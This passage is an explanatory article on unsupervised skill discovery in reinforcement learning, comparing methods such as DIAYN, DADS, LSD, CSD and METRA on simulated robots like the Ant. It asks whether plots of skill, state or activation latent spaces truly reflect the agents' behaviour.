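# Explaining reinforcement-learning skills through latent space, and whether the picture matches the behaviour

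## What a skill, a policy and a latent space are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and observing what follows. Usually a designer supplies a score, the reward, and the agent learns behaviour that earns a high score. In unsupervised skill discovery, the agent instead learns a range of behaviours without a score from the designer, and a short list of numbers, the skill vector, selects one of them. A list of two numbers can be plotted as a point, so researchers plot these vectors, or related quantities that the training produces, and infer from the plot what the agent has learned. Showing that the plot matches the agent's movements requires separate evidence.

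At each step the agent observes a state s, a description of its situation, and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend on s and a, and usually returns a reward r. (What the agent observes can differ from the state, but many texts, including Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), use one letter for both.) A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A rollout is one run of the policy in the environment, and its record, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on to the last state, is a trajectory.

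The Ant, a simulated robot, is an example. Gymnasium's *Ant*, a documentation page from a library of test environments, describes a torso with four legs of two parts each. The robot is 75 cm tall and weighs less than a kilogram. An action consists of eight torques between −1 and 1, one for each hinge, and one step lasts 0.05 seconds. Designers choose what the state includes. A common version has 29 numbers: the torso's position (x, y and height), four numbers for its orientation, eight hinge angles, and fourteen velocities. Gymnasium's default version leaves out x and y and adds 78 numbers for contact forces.

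The default reward gives the Ant a point for every step on which its torso stays at a healthy height, adds its forward speed, and subtracts a little for large torques and hard contacts. An agent that trains on this reward should learn to run to the right, but the reward gives it no incentive to learn to run to the left, turn round or stand still.

### Learning behaviours without a reward

Without a reward, a reinforcement-learning environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states and the rules by which one state leads to the next. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives several practical reasons to train an agent in such an environment. In some tasks the agent receives a reward only when it reaches a goal, so at first it has almost nothing to learn from. In others a person has to judge each attempt, and people's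 time costs more than simulation. It is also hard to write a reward that produces the intended behaviour, and in an unfamiliar environment people may not know which tasks will matter. An agent that has already learned many ways of moving can reuse them as building blocks when it is given a task.

To hold many behaviours in one policy, skill discovery gives the policy a second input. A skill-conditioned policy π(a|s,z) chooses the action from the current state s and a skill vector z. Before each rollout the training procedure draws z from a prior p(z), a probability distribution that in most methods the designer fixes in advance, and then keeps the same z until the episode ends. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, write the probability of drawing a skill z and then seeing a trajectory τ as

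p(τ, z) = p(z) · p(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ, z) · p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ).

The skill vector appears twice in this formula, once when the procedure draws it and once in the policy. The starting state and the physics don't depend on it, so if two skills produce systematically different rollouts, the difference must come from the actions.

For the Ant, Park and colleagues use a skill vector of two numbers and scale it to length one, so every skill is a point on a circle. One such point is z = (0.6, 0.8), since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Before training, the network responds to these numbers arbitrarily. After training with METRA, which rewards movement in a learned space along the direction given by z, the same vector typically makes the Ant run across the floor in one direction, and z = (−0.6, −0.8) makes it run in another. DIAYN, by Eysenbach and colleagues, rewards behaviours that a second network can tell apart,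 and it picks each skill from a finite list of codes with equal probability. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) still uses this general set-up, drawing z from a prior and fixing it for the whole episode.

Fixing z makes it a label for a stretch of behaviour rather than an input that changes from moment to moment. This is a convention of training, and later users of the policy don't have to follow it. When Park and colleagues apply the trained Ant to new tasks, a higher-level controller chooses a new skill every 25 steps, and in their goal-reaching tests on the Ant they recompute z at every step. A plot made from full episodes with one constant skill may therefore describe a way of running the policy that later users never use.

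### Three spaces with one name

In this literature "latent space" can mean any of three things, and all three end up as dots or lines on a page.

The skill space is the set from which the procedure draws z. For the Ant, this set is the unit circle. For a finite list of skills, it is a set of one-hot codes, which are vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A point in the skill space is a command and contains no record of what the Ant did.

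The state latent space comes from a different network, the state encoder φ, which takes a state and returns a short vector. METRA trains φ together with the policy, and for the Ant it compresses the 29 numbers of the state to two. A point φ(s) represents what the encoder keeps of the Ant's state at one moment. When Park and colleagues plotted φ(s) along rollouts of the Ant, the two coordinates tracked the robot's x and y position on the floor and carried little information about its hinge angles.

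The activation space belongs to the policy network. Between its input and output, this network computes layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Park and colleagues use two hidden layers of 1,024 units. A point in this space is the set of activations the network produces for one state and one skill vector. With their settings, the three spaces compare as follows.

| Space | What one point stands for on the Ant | Numbers per point | How one 200-step rollout looks |
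|---|---|---|---|
| Skill space | A command that selects a behaviour | 2, on a circle | One dot |
| State latent space | The Ant's situation at one moment, as φ summarises it | 2 | A path of 201 dots |
| Activation space | The policy network's response to a state and a skill | 1,024 per hidden layer | 200 dots |

Park and colleagues write Z for both the set of skill vectors and the space into which φ maps states, because their method compares directions in one with directions in the other. Using the same letter makes it easy to confuse a command, the skill vector, with an outcome, the mapped state. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same method but uses Z for the "latent skill space" and has φ map states into a separate d-dimensional space of real numbers.

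Suppose a figure shows 48 dots spread evenly round a circle. If the dots are skill vectors, the figure shows how somebody chose the skills, and it would look the same for an Ant that had learned nothing. If they are the encoder's outputs for the final states of 48 rollouts, the figure describes behaviour as φ encodes it, and the rollouts ended in states that φ separates. If they are activations, the network computed 48 different internal patterns. Because z is one of the network's inputs, those patterns can differ even where the output torques are nearly equal.

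The first of these readings needs qualifying, because some methods give the skill space content before the agent has moved. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) starts from a dataset of example motions and represents each one as a direction on a sphere. The policy then learns to imitate the motions at those directions and to find new behaviour in between. The arrangement on the sphere carries information about the example motions and how the method embedded them, but the policy still has to learn to reproduce those motions.

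Recent papers plot latent spaces of skills, states and policy activations. *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots skill vectors from a recorded dataset in two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep nearby points close together. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) plots a state latent space by reducing 32-dimensional representations of maze environments to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. *S2A2* (2026), a paper on robot arms that learn from sound as well as sight, plots activations from the middle and last layers of the policy, which it calls "latent states".

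"Latent" is also used more loosely to mean hidden, without necessarily involving an encoder or skill vector. In *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) look for "latent" phases of walking, such as a leg's stance and swing phases, in robots including the Ant. They cluster states and actions from the robot's own trajectories.

### Mutual information and temporal distance

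Mutual information is one of two quantities that shape many of these latent spaces. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For states S and skills Z, it is I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about which skill is running and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the state.

Suppose the Ant has four equally likely skills. Before the final state is observed, the uncertainty about which skill is in use is ln 4, or about 1.39 in the natural-logarithm units that Eysenbach and colleagues use. If each skill takes the Ant to a different corner of the floor, the final state identifies the skill, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1.39. If two skills end in the east and two in the west, and nothing else distinguishes the skills in each pair, the final state leaves two candidates. The remaining uncertainty is then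 ln 2, about 0.69, and so is the mutual information. If the Ant stands still under every skill, the mutual information is zero.

This calculation does not use distance. Four corners ten metres apart and four spots ten centimetres apart give the same 1.39, as long as an observer can tell the four apart without error. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable, even if they do not differ in any way a person would care about.

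Temporal distance is the smallest number of environment steps that can take the agent from one state to another. *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the earliest step at which some policy gives the agent a non-zero chance of being in the second state. It therefore depends on which moves are possible and not on how likely they are. If the environment involves chance, the agent may take more steps than this.

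Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Ant is standing in state A and lying on its back in state B. One rollout gets from A to B in 60 steps, another takes 45, and the shortest possible route takes 40. The temporal distance from A to B is then 40 steps, or two seconds of simulated time. From the two rollouts alone, we would know only that it is at most 45. If the Ant needs 90 steps to right itself and return, the distance from B to A is 90, and if it cannot right itself, the distance is infinite. A flat plot with ordinary distances cannot show this asymmetry, because the distance between two points on it is the same in both directions.

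Temporal distance also differs from distance across the floor. Two spots on either side of a long wall may be half a metre apart, yet the agent may need hundreds of steps to get from one to the other. The number of steps between two situations is the same whether the agent receives joint angles or camera images, which is why Park and colleagues chose temporal distance for agents that learn from pixels.

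### What a tidy plot leaves open

When the rollouts of a METRA-trained Ant are plotted in the state latent space, each one traces a path. Ideally, the paths leave the centre as straight rays, with one ray and one colour for each skill. Such a plot would suggest that the agent has learned to run in every direction, and for the Ant that may well be right, because φ followed x and y so closely. But φ encodes only part of the state, so two rays could look equally clean while one Ant trots and the other drags a leg. Park and colleagues say that their two-dimensional space captures running in all directions, "not necessarily covering every possible leg pose".

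A straight path in φ's output does not have to be straight on the floor either, because φ is non-linear and can map a curved path to a straight one. This is worth checking because DIAYN's Ant skills jump and walk in many kinds of curve, and Eysenbach and colleagues report that none walks in a straight line. A plot of the skill codes, which are separate by construction, would not show this.

Papers differ in how much they conclude from such figures. The 2026 work on quality-diversity skills first says only that a wider spread of dots suggests its method might be using more of the space than a rival does. After also examining rollouts in a kitchen and a maze, it concludes that the space captures "the underlying manifold of useful motions". The rollouts support part of that claim, since they show distinct interactions with objects. The spread of the dots supports much less of it, because vectors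 that lie far apart can still select similar movements.

Clusters raise the same difficulty. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) trained a policy on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They ran the policy from 100 starting states and recorded the 64 activations of the network's second-to-last layer at each step. Clustering the trajectories in that activation space gave 17 groups with clear boundaries, but many of the groups seemed to mix several kinds of behaviour. One contained the car accelerating right while moving right, accelerating left while moving right, and accelerating left while moving left.

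When Remman and Lekkas first compressed the activations to 13 dimensions, they got 42 finer groups, a few of which still looked mixed at a glance. They had also tuned the compression by eye, choosing the setting whose two-dimensional picture separated the data most clearly while keeping the trajectories structured. The clear separation in the picture is partly a result of that choice, so it is not independent evidence that the policy has clearly separate modes.

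They could see the mixing because Mountain Car's state has only two numbers, position and velocity. They plotted the clusters on those two axes and looked at what the car was doing. The Ant's state has 29 numbers, too many to view at once, which is why people draw a projection and also why a wrong one is hard to notice.

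## Skills as codes that can be told apart

A plot of skill vectors can reveal different things about an agent, depending on how training linked the vectors to behaviour. One family of methods, which goes back to 2016, trains the agent so that an observer should be able to identify the skill vector from the states the agent visits.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) motivates this with an example of three skills. One always takes the agent to state s₁ and the other two always take it to s₂, so the three codes produce only two different outcomes. The mutual information between skill and final state is therefore at most ln 2, which it reaches when the agent uses the skill that leads to s₁ half of the time. How the agent divides the other half between the two duplicates makes no difference.

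### From mutual information to a reward

The reduction in uncertainty about the skill, H(Z) − H(Z|S), equals the reduction in uncertainty about the state:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

The form in H(S) is large when the agent reaches many different states overall but each skill reaches its own states predictably. Computing it requires the probability of each state averaged over all skills, which is hard to obtain. The form in H(Z) requires only the probability of each skill given the state, which a network can learn to estimate from examples.

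Let p(z|s) be the true probability that skill z was running when the agent reached state s. Then

I(S;Z) = E[log p(z|s)] − E[log p(z)],

where E is an average over skills from the prior and the states they lead to. Nobody knows p(z|s) exactly, so these methods train a discriminator q(z|s) to approximate it. The error from this substitution is

E[log p(z|s)] − E[log q(z|s)] = E[KL(p(·|s) ‖ q(·|s))].

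KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is zero when they agree and never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound, the variational bound:

I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)].

The quantity in the brackets is the agent's reward. Training the discriminator narrows the gap between the two sides, and training the policy on the reward raises the bound. A low reward can therefore mean either that the skills are alike or that the discriminator has not yet learned to separate them.

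Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) applies the discriminator to the state in which a skill ends. DIAYN, which followed in 2018, applies it to every state the skill visits, so the policy receives a reward at each step. Eysenbach and colleagues also add a bonus for acting randomly, H(A|S,Z), weighted by 0.1, and fix the prior p(z) as uniform.

VIC can also learn the prior over skills, by choosing well-rewarded skills more often. When Eysenbach and colleagues added a learned prior to their method, the agent mostly practised skills that were already distinct, and the others stopped improving. The effective number of skills fell by a factor of ten. VIC does not require a learned prior, though, and Gregor and colleagues used a uniform one in their first grid-world experiment.

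DIAYN starts each episode by drawing a skill z, which the policy follows for up to 1,000 steps. At each visited state, the discriminator assigns a probability to every skill, and the agent receives a reward of log q(z|s) − log p(z) for the skill it is running. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then updates the policy to increase this reward, while the discriminator learns to predict z from the states just visited. The policy and discriminator improve together because the agent earns more reward when the discriminator identifies the skill correctly.

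Suppose there are four equally likely skills, so p(z) = 0.25. In some state, the discriminator gives the running skill a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The reward is log(0.97/0.25), about 1.36, close to the maximum of log 4, about 1.39. If the discriminator cannot tell the skills apart, it gives each one 0.25 and the reward is log(0.25/0.25) = 0. If it gives most of the probability to a wrong skill and only 0.01 to the running one, the reward is about −3.22.

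Gregor and colleagues interpret the average reward as the logarithm of the number of skills that the agent can tell apart by their outcomes. An average of 1.36 corresponds to 3.9 skills out of four. The term −log p(z) is the same for every skill under a uniform prior, but it keeps the reward from falling below zero as long as the discriminator does at least as well as chance. Without it, an agent could do best by ending the episode early, for example by falling over.

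### Why a centimetre pays as well as ten metres

Like mutual information, the reward does not measure distance, even when a skill's outcome varies from run to run. Suppose the four skills end near the four corners of a square, with random scatter around each corner. If the square has sides of 1 cm and the scatter has a standard deviation of 3.5 mm in each direction, an ideal discriminator assigns a probability of 0.97 to the correct skill when that skill ends exactly on its own corner. The probability is also 0.97 if the sides are 10 m and the scatter is 3.5 m. Both sets of skills earn the same reward, about 1.36 at the corners, although the skills in the second set end 1,000 times as far apart.

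If the scatter stays at 3.5 mm while the corners move from 1 cm to 10 m apart, the probability rises from 0.97 to almost exactly 1, and the reward rises from 1.36 to 1.39. The thousandfold increase in distance adds only 0.03 to the reward, so an agent that has to learn a difficult gait to cover those ten metres has very little incentive to do so.

The randomness bonus in DIAYN partly counteracts this. Random actions widen the scatter, so skills have to move further apart to stay recognisable. Eysenbach and colleagues show that in a grid world, the best solution without the bonus divides the cells between the skills, and that with the bonus the objective favours divisions with short borders. The layout of the environment therefore matters somewhat, but once the scatter no longer overlaps, more distance again adds almost nothing.

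The reward also keeps agents near places they already know. The discriminator has no examples from a new state, so it probably misidentifies the skill there and the agent earns little. Gregor and colleagues report this as one of the two main problems with their algorithm. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of such methods, describes it as "actively discouraging exploration".

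The codes also do not show which skills are more alike, because with four one-hot codes, every pair is √2 apart. Swapping two skills' codes in both the policy and the discriminator does not change any reward. Four points on a plane cannot all be equally far from one another, so a flat drawing of the codes makes some pairs look closer than others when they are not.

When skills are vectors on a circle, the mutual information doesn't depend on which skills are neighbours. Cutting the circle into arcs and rearranging them, each with its behaviours, would leave it unchanged. If nearby vectors do select similar movements, the likely reason is that neural networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs. Gregor and colleagues expected this to happen "in practice". In *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, however, Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019) say that VIC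 and DIAYN generalise poorly to codes between those the agent practised, and that constructing policies that generalise to such codes is an open problem. Nearby codes may therefore produce different behaviour, so a reader of a plot has to check with rollouts.

### Reading a skill off a trajectory

The policy turns a skill vector into behaviour, and the discriminator infers the skill from the resulting states. For each state, which has 111 numbers for the Ant in DIAYN's experiments, it returns one probability per skill. The discriminator is therefore a projection that training produces without extra work. Gregor and colleagues plotted this projection for a grid world with 30 skills. They drew one small map per skill and shaded each cell by the discriminator's probability for that skill there. The maps show separate, compact regions where the skills end.

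Eysenbach and colleagues used the same projection to label whole trajectories. Given the states of an expert's trajectory, without the actions, they multiply the discriminator's probabilities over all the states and choose the skill with the largest product:

ẑ = arg max over z of ∏ₜ q(z|sₜ).

A single bad mismatch lowers the product sharply. Suppose a trajectory has three states, and skill A receives 0.4 in each, while skill B receives 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. The products are 0.064 for A and 0.015 for B, so the trajectory is labelled A, even though B is more likely in two of the three states.

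Eysenbach and colleagues ran 600 such imitation tasks on simple control problems, using 50 skills. For each task they retrieved the most likely skill, ran it, and measured how far its states were from the expert's. The distance fell as the discriminator's score for the chosen skill rose, so a low score predicted a poor match. Variants with only five skills, with actions that were less random, or with a learned prior produced worse imitations. In a separate demonstration on the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged robot that moves along a line, the method imitated standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but failed at a handstand.

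These results support limited explanations such as "This trajectory looks most like skill 12", which anyone with the policy can test by running skill 12 and comparing. A high score is some evidence that the two will look alike. However, the experts were skills the same algorithm had learned in another training run with a different random seed. A person's demonstration could contain movements unlike anything the algorithm tends to find, and the 600 tasks don't show how well the score would work on such a demonstration.

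The label also leaves out much of what people usually want from an explanation. The probabilities add up to 1 over the available skills, so there is no output for "none of these", and a handstand gets a label even if none of the skills is a handstand. The product doesn't depend on the order of the states or, by design, on the actions. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that an observer cannot see how hard a robot arm grips a cup if the cup doesn't move. The number 12 doesn't describe a movement either, so somebody has to watch the skill and give it a name such as "backflip".

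Eysenbach and colleagues show that, with a perfect discriminator, the formula picks the skill whose states best cover the expert's states (an M-projection). It penalises a skill heavily for missing states the expert visits, but much less for visiting states the expert avoids. A skill that walks and then falls over could therefore be the best available label for an expert that only walks.

### Cheetahs that hold a pose

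If the reward depends only on how recognisable a skill is, a robot should be able to earn it by standing still in different ways. *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance* (Klemsdal, Herland and Murad, 2021) reports this for DIAYN trained on the half-cheetah, where many skills settled into static poses. The paper shows six skills in which the robot only shakes around a fixed position, and the discriminator told them apart with over 90 per cent accuracy. With 50 skills, a probability of 0.9 for the right one would give a reward of log(0.9/0.02), or about 3.81 out of a possible 3.91, so running could add only about 0.1.

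A plot of the discriminator's output for these skills would show clean clusters. The clusters would mean that the discriminator can tell the skills apart, but they would not be evidence of 50 ways of moving.

This is consistent with Eysenbach and colleagues, who report half-cheetah skills that run forwards and backwards and do flips. Klemsdal and colleagues measured all 50 skills over 1,000 steps each, and also found a few that travelled a long way, but most went nowhere. The table gives displacement along the robot's forward axis, in the simulator's units and averaged over five training runs. "Projected to 5" and "projected to 3" refer to their remedy.

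| Robot and discriminator input | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, full state | −9.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 76.6 |
| Half-cheetah, projected to 3 | −88.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 99.0 |
| Half-cheetah, projected to 5 | −129.0 | −6.1 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 121.2 |
| Ant, full state | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ant, projected to 5 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

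The remedy is to restrict the discriminator's input. Eysenbach and colleagues had already suggested using a hand-picked function of the state, such as the position of the Ant's centre of mass, so that skills could be told apart only by changes in that position. Klemsdal and colleagues learn the function instead. They collect states from an expert policy that runs well and from a policy that acts at random, then train a linear map together with a classifier that separates the two kinds of state. They keep only the map, which compresses the half-cheetah's 17-number state to three or five numbers. DIAYN then runs as before, except that its discriminator receives only the compressed state.

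A small test in a walled square shows the effect. The expert heads for the lower right, and the map reduces the agent's two coordinates to one. Ordinary DIAYN spread ten skills in all directions. With the map, the discriminator received only the one coordinate, and movement that left it unchanged no longer affected the reward, so the skills separated along one direction and varied freely across it.

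On the half-cheetah, the remedy produced much faster skills in both directions, though the median skill still hardly moved. It did not help on the Ant. Klemsdal and colleagues found that the learned map had kept the torso's forward velocity but mixed it with the velocities of all eight joints. Twitching one joint is easier than walking, and the two can look alike in the compressed state. Some of these discriminators still exceeded 90 per cent accuracy. The method also needs an expert who already behaves well, which partly defeats the aim of learning without supervision.

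### How DADS, VISR and CIC change the geometry

Several later methods still use mutual information but change what must identify the skill. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, VIC uses the final state, DIAYN uses the visited states and DADS uses the transitions between states.

DADS comes from Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*. It maximises the information between the skill and the next state when the current state is already known:

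I(S′;Z|S) = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,Z).

"Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills" replaces the discriminator with a model q(s′|s,z) that predicts the next state from the current state and the skill. The reward is high when the model predicts the observed next state better from the skill being run than from randomly drawn skills. The robot's current pose is no longer enough to identify the skill, and each skill vector acquires a predictable effect. A planner can therefore simulate many sequences of skill vectors and shift its next candidates towards a weighted average of those that scored well.

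Averaging skill vectors makes sense only if the vectors between good ones tend to be good too. DADS uses a continuous skill space, which makes this possible, but its objective has no term that enforces it. The objective also has no term for the distance between states, so short predictable steps can receive as much reward as long ones.

VISR, by Hansen and colleagues, gives angles between skill vectors a definite role. It scales the skill vector z and the output of a state encoder φ to length one, and restricts the discriminator so that, up to a constant,

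log q(z|s) = φ(s)·z.

The dot product is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. States and skills now lie on the same sphere, and the reward for a skill is highest in states that φ maps onto that skill's direction. Two skill vectors 10 degrees apart are about 0.17 apart in a straight line, so their rewards can't differ by more than 0.17 in any state, a guarantee that one-hot codes lack.

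However, the guarantee covers only rewards, so behaviour can still change abruptly. If going left and going right round an obstacle earn nearly the same reward, a small turn of z can switch the agent from one route to the other. Since φ still learns by making skills recognisable, an angle on the sphere doesn't correspond to a fixed number of metres or steps. *APS* (2021), which builds on VISR, reports that VISR explores inefficiently.

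CIC, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines mutual information with a separate bonus for exploration. The bonus gives the agent a reason to leave familiar states, which recognisability alone does not. CIC trains its representations contrastively, matching each piece of behaviour to its own skill and separating it from other skills. The usual skill vector has 64 numbers, so nobody can plot the skill space directly, and any two-dimensional picture of it needs a further projection that adds its own distortions.

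### How these methods compare with later ones

These results date from 2016 to 2022, and later methods have done better on the standard robot tests. In 2023, Park and colleagues ran DIAYN, DADS and CIC on the same code base as METRA, which uses temporal distance, and measured how much ground the skills covered across eight random seeds. METRA covered the most in most environments. DIAYN and CIC did not learn to make a simulated quadruped or humanoid walk from camera images, and Park and colleagues left DADS out of those tests because predicting whole images required too much computation. They attribute the poor coverage to the fact that mutual information does not include a measure of distance, and CIC's exploration bonus did not make up for this.

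Zheng and colleagues dispute part of that diagnosis, arguing that METRA fits within the mutual-information framework. In 2024, the method they derived from this reading roughly matched METRA and outperformed DIAYN, DADS, CIC and VISR in most settings, though on the half-cheetah all the methods reached goals about equally well. But when they rewarded the Ant with the plain mutual-information bound, their method failed to discover skills. It worked when they left out the part of the bound that compares the agent's movement with randomly drawn skills, and rewarded only movement in the direction of the commanded skill vector.

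## Skills as directions of movement

The methods in this section treat a skill vector as a direction in the state latent space and reward the agent when its encoded state moves that way, whereas in DIAYN the vector is a label for a discriminator to recover. Seohong Park is the first author of the three papers that developed the idea, which introduced LSD in 2022 and CSD and METRA in 2023. The three methods use the same form of reward but measure the distance between two states differently, and this measure determines which movements are worth learning.

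### LSD and the reward for going further

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, start from the variational bound in VIC, which infers the skill from the first and last states of a rollout. They assume that the discriminator returns a normal distribution centred on φ(s_T) − φ(s₀), the change in the encoder's output over the whole rollout. The log-probability of the skill is then, up to a constant, minus half the squared distance between z and that change. Multiplying out the square gives

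−½‖z − (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))‖² = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z − ½‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖² − ½‖z‖².

The last term is constant on average because the prior over skills is fixed. The first term grows as the encoded state moves further along z, and the second penalises long movements in any direction. Together they are largest when the change in the encoded state equals z, so an agent gains nothing by moving beyond that point. LSD keeps the first term and drops the second.

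On its own, the first term has an obvious flaw. The encoder could multiply all its outputs by a million, and the smallest twitch of a leg would then earn a huge reward. LSD prevents this with a Lipschitz constraint, a limit on how much a function may stretch distances:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

LSD keeps any two states no further apart in the latent space than their original state vectors are, so the agent can only move a long way in the latent space by changing its real state at least as much. It enforces this limit through spectral normalisation, which rescales the weights in each layer of the encoder.

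When each skill was a pair of numbers, LSD made the Ant run far from its starting point in almost every direction. Most rival methods learned only static postures unless the researchers restricted their inputs by hand, for example to the x and y coordinates. Park and colleagues divided the floor into one-unit squares and counted how many the agent visited over 200 rollouts. Averaged over eight training runs, LSD reached more squares than any rival, including those with restricted inputs, on both the Ant and a simulated humanoid.

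For a finite list of N skills, LSD gives each skill a code with 1 in its own position and −1/(N−1) in the others, so four skills have codes such as (1, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓). These codes average to zero, so a behaviour that ignores the code earns zero on average. With ordinary one-hot codes, such a behaviour can still earn a reward. Suppose the agent learns a single long run and performs it whatever the code. The encoder can map this run onto the first axis, so that the first of four codes earns the full distance and the other three earn nothing. The agent then earns a quarter of the distance on average, with no diversity in its behaviour.

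The choice of skill space also changed what the Ant learned. It learned mainly to run when each skill was a pair of numbers. With a list of 16 recentred codes instead, it learned five ways of moving about, six rotations, three poses and two flips. A reader who saw only a plot of the first agent's skills might conclude that this training teaches an Ant only to run, although the same kind of reward also taught the second agent to flip.

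### CSD and movements that are hard to produce

Euclidean distance weights every number in the state equally. In a simulated task called Fetch, a robot arm can push an object across a table. Moving the gripper by 20 cm changes the state as much as moving the object by 20 cm, but is much easier to learn. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows that LSD and DIAYN learn to move the gripper but not the object. LSD had moved objects in the 2022 experiments, but the researchers had configured it to consider only the object.

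CSD replaces the right-hand side of LSD's constraint with another function:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y).

Park and colleagues prove that d can be any non-negative function, even one that breaks the usual rules for distances, because the constraint turns it into a function that obeys them. If d puts A and C 10 apart but B only 2 from each, the encoder can place A and C at most 4 apart, because the straight line between them cannot be longer than the route through B.

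For d, CSD uses a measure of how surprising a transition is. A network learns from the agent's current rollouts to predict the mean μ(s) and the covariance Σ(s) of the next state, and the distance is

d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gripper's position after one step typically varies by 1 cm around the prediction and the object's by 0.1 cm. A 1 cm deviation then has a distance of 1² / 1² = 1 for the gripper and 1² / 0.1² = 100 for the object, so the encoder can assign a much longer movement to pushing the object. Once the agent pushes the object regularly, the predicted variation grows, the distance for the same push shrinks, and the incentive shifts to something harder.

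Park and colleagues tested CSD in six environments with robot arms and walking robots, and report that it clearly outperformed earlier skill-discovery methods. To their knowledge, it was the first method to learn varied ways of manipulating the Fetch object without supervision or hand-picked features. CSD's distance measure changes during training, so a length in its latent space depends on what the agent found difficult at that stage, which makes plots of the space harder to interpret.

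### From the Wasserstein measure to METRA's reward

LSD and CSD compute distance from the numbers in the state, which is not very informative when those numbers are the pixels of a camera image. METRA uses temporal distance instead, and Park and colleagues derive its reward from a general measure of dependence between states and skills.

Mutual information can be written as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions: p(s,z), in which each state comes with the skill that produced it, and p(s)p(z), in which states and skills are paired at random. The divergence ignores how far apart the states are. The Wasserstein dependency measure, which Ozair and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the same two distributions with the Wasserstein distance W:

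I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z)).

If each distribution were a heap of sand, W would be the smallest average distance the sand would have to move to turn one heap into the other. W depends on the distances between states, so skills that end far apart can score higher than skills that end close together.

Finding the cheapest way to move the sand is hard to do directly. A standard result, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, turns the task into a search for a scoring function f:

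I_W(S;Z) = sup { E over p(s,z) of f(s,z) − E over p(s)p(z) of f(s,z) }.

Here "sup" means the largest value over all 1-Lipschitz functions f, which are functions whose output changes by no more than the distance between their inputs. A good f gives high scores to states paired with their own skills and low scores to random pairs. An agent could use this as a reward, but it would have to draw many extra skills for each state to estimate the second average.

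To avoid that problem, METRA writes the score as an inner product, f(s,z) = φ(s)·ψ(z), where φ encodes states and ψ encodes skills. This product can approximate any continuous f if φ and ψ have enough dimensions, but using only two restricts the functions it can represent. METRA also limits φ and ψ separately, which Park and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly equivalent to limiting f.

Next, METRA applies the measure only to the last state of the rollout, as VIC does, and splits the journey to that state into steps:

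φ(s_T) = φ(s₀) + Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)).

This sum telescopes because every intermediate φ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The starting state does not depend on the skill, so φ(s₀) contributes equally to the two averages and drops out. METRA then sets ψ(z) = z and uses a zero-mean prior, so the average over random pairs also vanishes. The need for a zero mean also explains LSD's recentred codes, a choice in the earlier paper that Park and colleagues call rather "ad-hoc".

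The remaining ingredient is the distance. Under temporal distance, the Lipschitz limit on φ is equivalent to a limit on single steps, because a route of k steps, each of length at most 1, cannot cover more than k. The full problem is therefore to choose a policy and an encoder that

maximise E[ Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))·z ], subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for all adjacent states s and s′.

At each step, the agent receives the reward r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, the inner product of its displacement in latent space and the skill vector z. Park and colleagues show that LSD and CSD solve the same problem but measure distance differently.

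| Method | Upper limit on the latent distance between two states | Movement that earns most |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | Euclidean distance between the states' numbers | Large changes in any of the numbers |
| CSD | How surprising the transition is, given the current skills | Changes the agent can rarely produce so far |
| METRA | Number of steps between the states | Journeys that need many steps even by the shortest route |

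The derivation sets ψ(z) = z, so METRA searches only for skills that move in a straight line through the latent space. Park and colleagues say this might restrict the skills' diversity.

### What one step earns, and how to choose a skill for a goal

Suppose the Ant takes a step whose latent displacement is (0.6, 0.3). Its length is about 0.67, within the limit of 1. The reward depends on the skill in use:

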